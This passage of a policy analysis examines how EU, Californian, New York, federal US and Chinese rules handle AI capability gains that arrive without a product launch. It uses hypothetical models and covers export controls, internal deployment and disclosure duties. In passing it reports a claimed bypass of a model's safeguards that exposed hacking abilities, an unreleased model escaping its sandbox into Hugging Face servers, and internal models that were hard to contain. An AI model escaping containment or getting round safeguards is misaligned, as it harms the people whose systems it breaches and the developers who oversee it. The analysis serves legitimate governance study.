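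Another California law, AB 2013, comes closer to covering Alder's spring training. It requires a developer to post documentation about its training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians, according to CalMatters' database of state bills. The statute counts any update that materially changes performance as a substantial modification, including the results of retraining, and has no compute threshold. Alder's developer would therefore have to publish documentation in the spring describing the programming exercises it had used, but would not have to test what the model had learned from them.

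### Compute rules before SB 53

Like the EU, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 combined a definition based on capability with a reporting duty based on compute. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples included automated discovery of software flaws. But companies had to report only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or above a lower threshold for biological models, until the Commerce Department set other criteria.

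Those companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, which could have revealed a later capability gain in a covered model within a few months. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, now lists the order as defunct.

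California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because of its trigger. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection supports a capability threshold, and the second a trigger based on how a system is used.

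After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its recommendations influenced SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

### What SB 53 counts

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but not the computation a model uses to answer customers. The text does not specify whether developers must count the computation a model uses to write its own training data, which counts under the European Commission's guidelines.

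Alder's total, even after its second spring, is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or a ninth of the California threshold. Suppose a larger company offers a chatbot called Birch, whose model it pre-trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations. If the company later adds 8 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.03 × 10^26 and Birch becomes a frontier model through post-training alone, whether or not the company renames it.

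The result is different if someone else does the later training. California's law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that added 5 × 10^25 operations to Birch would seem to stay outside the law, because it had used only half that amount itself. The same company would be well above the European Commission's one-third criterion for becoming the new provider.

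Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to count. One company could use a jump in test scores, and another could use a new version number. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so the term may have no written definition for them.

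Smaller developers' reports also contain much less. Every frontier developer must state its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller company could therefore retrain a model on hacking and publish a complete report without mentioning hacking.

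Even large developers' assessments cover only a narrow set of risks. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the definition covers only conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used Birch to find flaws and then directed the attack personally, the attack would arguably fall outside the definition. Large developers test for such uses, but mainly because their own policies or the EU's Code of Practice require it.

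The table shows what would happen if Birch's owner gave every user a twentyfold larger token budget and changed nothing else.

| SB 53 duty | What triggers it | Would the larger budget trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any duty as a frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations of training | No |
| Transparency report | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Only if the company's framework treats the budget as a modification |
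| Review of the framework | One year since the last review | No, but the review is due anyway |
| Incident report to the state, within 15 days | Serious harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way | Only if an incident follows |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | No, but the summary is due anyway |

California's attorney general could argue that a much larger budget or a new set of tools creates a modified version of a model, because the law defines a model broadly, as a "machine-based system". However, a company whose framework mentioned only retraining would have a good counterargument. AISI's results suggest that a much larger budget could lengthen a capable model's time horizon on hacking tasks several times.

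SB 53 is stronger where a company has made specific promises, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. If Birch's owner promised to retest the model every three months, it would be legally required to do so. The company could still replace that promise with one to test "regularly", if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Developers have moved away from numerical triggers, which has reduced what California can enforce.

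Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, which will make it hard to recommend a capability threshold. Earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but now only the Legislature can change the definitions. A California Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that removed the attorney general's power and excluded models below the compute threshold.

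### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with different triggers. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also covered cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, which would have partly closed the gap in the EU's counting rules.

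Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced most of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that revenue rather than compute now determines which companies count as large developers. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute the same way as SB 53, also leaves "substantially modified" undefined, and drops the separate rule for distilled models. A larger token budget would therefore trigger as little in New York as in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

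The state's rules differ from California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a large developer's fine can reach $3 million for a repeated violation. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

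The statute lists only routine details for that statement, such as names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it lets the office require more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. If the office asked for scores on a standard hacking test, a sharp rise in a model's score could require a new filing, even without a launch or extra training. Nothing yet suggests that New York plans to do this, and a developer might challenge the requirement as going beyond the purpose of a registration form.

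### A classified capability threshold

At the federal level, the change came after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, attributes the executive order of 2 June to that model's hacking ability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, gives more credit to industry practice, saying the order formalised schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets trusted defenders use a model before the public can. Both explanations start with a capability, but companies had already told the government about it.

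The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

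*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that the proposed period was originally 90 days. It adds that public release usually comes after the partners' trial, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

This is a capability threshold of the kind the EU has not yet adopted. A small company's model could qualify even if it took little compute to train. The assessment would measure the skill that Alder gained, but not skill at making biological weapons. Developers offer access before a release, and the order doesn't mention updates to a model already on the market. Even if Alder's developer had joined the scheme in January, it might not have had to offer access again in the spring.

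A developer also can't check for itself whether its model meets a classified threshold. It has to ask the government, and it will only do that if it suspects the model is good at hacking. Alder's developer thought it was improving spreadsheet work, so it would have had no reason to ask.

The order explicitly states that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to a different statute.

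### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. Fable was a restricted version of Mythos 5, a model whose release the company had limited because of the model's hacking ability. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

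Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company prompted the action by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The workaround reportedly gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government,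 AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

The government's public account concerned Anthropic's behaviour as much as the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's claim that the company's reaction to the concerns had led to the controls. The official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

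Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, and the official had an interest in blaming the company. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell who described the danger correctly. But both accounts are consistent with a reported bypass that came to light after the launch. Neither model had changed. Officials already knew that Mythos could hack, but they now believed that ordinary users could reach some of that ability through Fable.

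The episode is therefore a case of late discovery, although a recent launch had made people look. If the report to officials was right, a transparency report published under SB 53 at the launch would already have been out of date. SB 53 would not have required a new transparency report for the bypass alone.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had judged the safeguards appropriate after the department reviewed the risk of diversion to forbidden users. Fable 5 stayed under control until 30 June, when the department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts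 export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

### The legal basis

The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
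- A regulation that allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers the risk to military intelligence plausible, given reports about the models, but calls a worldwide ban on that basis unprecedented. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners regardless of their country or occupation.

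The larger dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A user in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the technology itself was not transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked it.

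Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain.

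Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether it had the power to impose them. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

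### Voluntary access or licensing?

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

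The government soon became involved in choosing the early users too. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, cites two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models first. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner argues that no single step created it, but that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional when it had just watched the government force a competitor's models offline. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion in June. OpenAI did not need a permit, so the denial may be legally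 accurate, but a company that postpones a launch at the government's request and goes ahead when officials agree behaves much as it would under a licence.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect testing, because the UK's AISI examines many American models before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

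### Official discretion as a trigger

The episode shows the advantages of letting officials decide case by case. The Commerce Department did not have to wait for a new product category or calculate anyone's training compute, and it acted within days of Fable's launch, whereas China needed eight and a half months to bring a rule for ChatGPT into force. Officials could in principle use the same kind of letter against an old model with better tools, a quietly retrained one, or one whose users had discovered something alarming, and no other US rule covers all three.

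But someone has to tell them, as another company did in June. In Alder's first spring, nobody had noticed the gain, and no competitor had a reason to investigate a modest office chatbot. The America First Policy Institute expects the voluntary scheme to give the government earlier knowledge of new capabilities. That should help with the largest developers' models before release, but much less with small developers and later updates.

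Discretion could reduce what officials learn. A company that volunteers a worrying test result can't predict whether officials will ask for a minor correction or restrict the model worldwide, so it has a reason to test less or report later. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this. A published standard would weaken that incentive, because a company could work out in advance how officials would respond to a given result.

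The decision is also hard to judge afterwards because the government has not published a rule that would distinguish Fable's bypass from others. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release almost nothing, since no company knows how to build perfect safeguards. Without such a rule, people may suspect the administration's motives, because it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, but thinks the secrecy and the earlier dispute leave little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt.

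There is less disagreement about whether the government should have some such power. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts security reviews before release as reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress suggests Congress might let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

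Mayer Brown describes a more modest change that would not need a new statute. Once the Commerce Department has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a temporary control category for models that have them. If those features included a score on a hacking test, the category would set a public capability threshold that a gain like Alder's could cross without a product launch. Developers would still need to be required to run the test.

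### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Trump also wants to replace the states' separate rules with a single national policy. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that aims to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI laws, partly because companies face a "patchwork" of different requirements. The order specifically criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. On 9 January 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

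An executive order can't cancel a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by August 2026, when the Center for American Progress was urging it to start work on one. No federal statute or court ruling is known to have displaced SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act since then. The RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January, though Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the firm Wiley, describe it as in tension with the administration's campaign for a single federal law.

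Alston & Bird suggests that companies could challenge SB 53 by arguing that it violates their freedom of speech by making them disclose internal risk assessments and plans for reducing risk, and that the administration could call state rules on testing "onerous and excessive". If the first argument succeeded, California would lose the part of the law most likely to reveal a capability gain. The basic reports on languages and intended uses would be easier to defend, but the public would learn almost nothing from them about what a model can do.

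California has left room for a federal standard. The state may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, and its Department of Technology must consider federal definitions when it recommends changes to the state's. But California can't align SB 53 with the NSA's threshold while that threshold is classified. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, large developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments for substantially modified models in either state, but the Commerce Department could still try to restrict a model by letter.

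## Which rules reach a model that only its developer uses?

Alder and Birch both have customers, who might notice when the underlying model changes. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, for a few months before a launch or for good. This is the purest case of a capability gain without a new product, since there is no launch, no outside user and usually no listed category of use. Yet staff may let the model write the company's software, run experiments, connect to outside systems or help build the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a programming agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve improved the efficiency of Google's data centres and of training the models it runs on.

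Suppose Birch's owner trains a second model, Cedar, with 3 × 10^26 operations and gives it to 200 engineers in March, with access to the company's code and servers. In June, after further training, Cedar finds sixteen of twenty planted software flaws, up from eight. Nobody outside the company has used either version, and the company has no plans to release one.

### How the private lead could grow

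Developers have long used models before releasing them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord gave a reason why that lead might grow. A company can use inference compute for its customers' tasks or to train better models inside the laboratory. To train a better model, the developer gives an existing one so much computation per problem that it performs well above its usual level, then trains a new model to reach the same answers directly. With extra computation, the new model does better still, and the developer repeats the cycle.

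AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go this way. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 without search, roughly the level of a human professional. So the model had learned much of what the search had found.

If the same cycle worked for language models, outsiders would see none of the progress until a launch. Ord was unsure whether it would work, because the gains might level off early or each round might take too long. Good moves are also easy to tell from bad ones in Go because the game has a clear winner, while much other work has no such clear result.

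Ord added that this training would count toward the EU's compute threshold but would trigger oversight only when the company deployed the model. The European Commission's later guidelines partly address this, since a developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins. But the Act defines a model's provider as a company that places it on the market, and Cedar's owner could argue that it will never place Cedar on the market.

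### Unreleased models in 2026

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and internal tests had shown that the models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

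The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also hard to compare with METR's figure of two months. But one result is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company gave to a limited group of staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A defender of internal use could fairly call this a success, because employees found the faults before the public had the model. But staff were already using a model with unknown faults, and no outside rule required anyone to look for them.

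In July, an OpenAI model under test broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

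OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once employees are using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that this monitoring covers every internal use involving tools.

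A rule tied to products doesn't provide the review before staff use. Cedar would have gone through that review in March. But it gained the new skill in June without moving to a new stage, so to catch the gain, the company would have needed a separate test of the update or a monitor that happened to detect the skill.

OpenAI has also proposed a check during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, the company argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. For now these are one company's practices, and OpenAI can change them.

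### The cryptography disclosure

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both made the discovery during tests of models they had not released. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, it is as old as the methods, but until recently nobody was publicly known to have noticed it. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods.

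Three days earlier, US security agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. An ability that no customer had used was therefore already changing government security policy.

It's tempting to conclude that a disclosure rule worked. However, the companies' statement mentions no legal duty, and none of the US rules discussed so far clearly created one:

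- SB 53 requires incident reports after serious harm, or when a model dangerously deceives its developer. A discovery during a test is neither.
- SB 53's summaries of internal risk go to the state of California, while the companies reported to the federal government.
- New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January.
- The White House's scheme for early access to models is voluntary.

The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI acted voluntarily, because they would have behaved the same way if a government contract or a confidential order had required the report. Outsiders also can't check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies are keeping the exact discovery dates secret.

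### What counts as supply in the EU

The EU AI Act was built on product law, in which duties usually begin when a company supplies something. Two phrases define that moment.

"Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges for it. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either directly to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union".

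The second phrase clearly covers internal use, but the Act applies it only to systems. A general-purpose model comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market. Cedar's owner could argue that it has not done this, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo replies that engineers rarely use a bare model. They use it with an interface, tools and permissions, and together these make up an AI system. On this argument, if staff in the company's Dublin office use that system, the company has put it into service for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97 of the Act, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply to Cedar.

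Another, simpler reading counts any use in the provider's own business as placing on the market. Pistillo finds it less persuasive because it would erase most of the difference between the two phrases.

Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes from the duties for models if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

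On that view, the answer for Cedar depends on how the engineers use it. If it writes and maintains the software that runs Birch, a regulator could call it essential to a product. If it only designs experiments for a model that doesn't exist yet, the company has a better defence. But the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and Cedar's training compute is thirty times the EU threshold. That sentence may override the exception for such models. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to replace them, so the company could still contest this.

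The company could also try to avoid the Act by barring its European staff from using Cedar. But the Act covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, which could include research results that Cedar produces in California and colleagues read in Dublin. Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how regulators will interpret "in the Union".

### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) is one of two further provisions that protect research. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It would cover Cedar's training and first tests but, in Pistillo's reading, would stop protecting the company once the engineers started using Cedar for ordinary work in March. Work like the cryptography tests might well stay exempt, as long as staff had not also begun to use the models for other purposes.

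Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Since AI companies describe much of their work as research, a broad reading could exempt nearly everything they do internally. Pistillo argues for a narrow reading, because the Act elsewhere distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented work. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product-oriented. The AI equivalent of a laboratory experiment might be training a small model to misbehave in order to study it. Making chips run more efficiently during training would be product-oriented.

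Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is used for pure science on an enormous scale, but a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. Cedar is an easier case because its engineers use it for ordinary programming as well as experiments, so scientific research can't be its sole purpose.

Pistillo concludes that internal use can bring a model under the Act, but still calls the question open. The Commission has done little to settle it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission promised to clarify what developers must do before a model reaches the market but offered no significant explanation in its guidelines.

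The obligations are clearer for a covered model that is planned for release. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess such a model during development, and their report must describe any use of it to build other models. Cedar has no planned release, so the company could decline to write a report unless the wider reading prevails.

### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 explicitly addresses internal use. It defines a frontier model by training compute, so Cedar qualifies without being released. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using such models internally. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

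If Cedar's owner tested the June version promptly, state officials could learn of the gain by September. Of the binding rules discussed here, SB 53 would most clearly bring an internal gain to a government's attention. But the duty is to summarise assessments, and SB 53 doesn't specify how often a company must make them or which tests it must run. A company that committed in its framework to one full test a year might have little to add in the other three summaries.

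The assessment also covers a narrow set of risks. If a dishonest employee used Cedar to find flaws and then directed an attack personally, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would arguably exclude the attack, as it would if a criminal did the same with Birch.

Federal measures add little. The White House's voluntary scheme is designed around upcoming releases, and Cedar has none planned. The Commerce Department's June letter did restrict use inside a company by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using two models, but it would have let American employees keep using them.

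### Chinese rules on public services

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover Cedar. Model filing and the national standard's duty to reassess after important updates are also aimed at public services. If Cedar's owner were in Hangzhou, it would not have to file Cedar in March or reassess it in June. General laws on data and network security would still apply to the company, but they don't require it to measure what Cedar can do.

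If the company then used Cedar's answers to train a small public chatbot, officials would test the chatbot before its launch but might never see the far stronger model behind it. TC260's safety framework covers the development of models, but it is voluntary. Chinese planners promised in November to set safety standards for the whole AI lifecycle, which could eventually close this gap.

### Objections to wider coverage

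The cryptography findings are a good argument for secrecy. If rules had required Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their models' new abilities immediately, attackers would have known where to look. Rivals could also learn from detailed reports which training methods work. Confidential reporting, as in California, addresses much of this concern, and the companies did tell the government about the weaknesses before the public. But outside researchers can't check a summary they never see, and a government office holding many such reports would be a target for spies.

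The objection about research freedom is harder to answer. In their joint statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Safety researchers also deliberately create dangerous behaviour to study it, and requiring approval for every such experiment could delay work that makes models safer. But a duty to report a serious finding doesn't require anyone to stop working. Legislators could also exempt small, controlled experiments, much as the AI Act does on Pistillo's reading, and have the duties begin when staff start to rely on a model.

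How much work a rule creates for developers depends on what triggers it. A developer may save many versions of a model during training, and fully assessing each one would be wasteful. A report on the whole company every few months would take far less work. So would a review before a model is opened to staff generally, like the one OpenAI has adopted.

Enforcement is a harder problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which compares EU, Californian and New York law, points out that regulators can't reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company uses them. A duty that officials can't check burdens honest companies most. Records of computing use and protected channels for employees would help, but officials who don't know Cedar exists won't know which records to request.

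Companies could also argue, correctly, that keeping a model internal reduces misuse by customers, because no criminal can sign up to use it. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model itself can still break out, as happened to Hugging Face, and an internal model often has access to code and servers that no customer would get.

Leaving internal use unregulated also gives companies a reason not to release their strongest models. To release Cedar, Birch's owner would have to publish a transparency report in California and first assess the model under EU law. According to Mills, some people in the industry would prefer to keep frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Birch's owner could then sell software or proofs produced by Cedar without releasing the model.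 Under the Commission's reading, the AI Act would probably cover that arrangement if the customers were in the EU, because Cedar would be essential to a service. In California, the public would probably get no transparency report.

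## Which trigger would catch which gain, and at what cost?

Keeping a model like Cedar inside the company is only the plainest way to improve AI without setting off a rule about products. The general argument against such rules has three premises:

1. Duties begin when a company launches a product or changes what the product does.
2. A model's dangerous abilities can rise without a launch or a change of function.
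3. Nothing else in the rule requires anyone to test for those abilities.

If all three premises hold, a dangerous gain can go unnoticed, though a company may test its models even when no law requires it, as OpenAI did before it paused work on Astra in August. Each premise also has exceptions, and the argument is weaker if they are broad.

### Rules that require a test after an update

Many rules have a clause about updates, so duties can also begin after a launch. China's standard for generative AI requires a new assessment after "important" updates, and the EU AI Act requires one after a substantial modification. But the company usually decides whether its own update qualifies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a policy can fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cites earlier experience in New York.

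Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers could write a clearer clause. Developers make new systems by fine-tuning, combining and scaffolding old ones. Under a strict definition of a "new" model, they would have to file paperwork after every minor tweak. A looser definition could easily miss the changes that matter, because nobody knows in advance which technical features will create serious risks.

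Even a perfect clause about updates applies only when the developer updates the model. If a customer raises the token budget, or users find an ability the model always had, the developer has no change to declare.

### Large gains usually arrive with a name

Models can improve without a launch, but critics of product triggers can exaggerate how often a large jump happens that way. Nineteen of the 20 models in METR's log had their own release names. Some gains that took little compute also came in named releases. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have missed o3-mini. A rule requiring a test at every named release would have caught it.

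This is a good argument for rules tied to releases, but not for rules tied to a kind of product, because o3-mini did the same sort of work as the models before it.

### Incident reports and lawsuits

Even when a product rule doesn't apply, other laws can prompt some checks for capability gains. This weakens the remaining premise, that nothing else would prompt anyone to check.

One possible trigger is incident reporting, which *The California Report* recommends for AI under the medical term "adverse event reporting". Its main attraction here is that regulators don't have to list every danger in advance. They define a reportable event by the harm, such as injury or financial loss, and learn about the cause from the reports. *The California Report* proposes making reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and starting with a narrow set of harms so that officials don't get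 too many trivial cases.

But people often fail to report even when the law requires it. *The California Report* cites evidence of low compliance with rules for reporting bad reactions to vaccines. Reporting works better when everyone wants the problem fixed, or when the system protects those who report, as the confidential scheme for aviation safety does. A criminal who discovers that a chatbot can break into computers does not want the problem fixed.

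One of the report's suggestions could make later gains harder to catch. Under it, a developer that tested its model thoroughly before release and published a summary might be exempt from compulsory reporting. Alder's developer could have qualified in January and then not had to report what the model learned in the spring.

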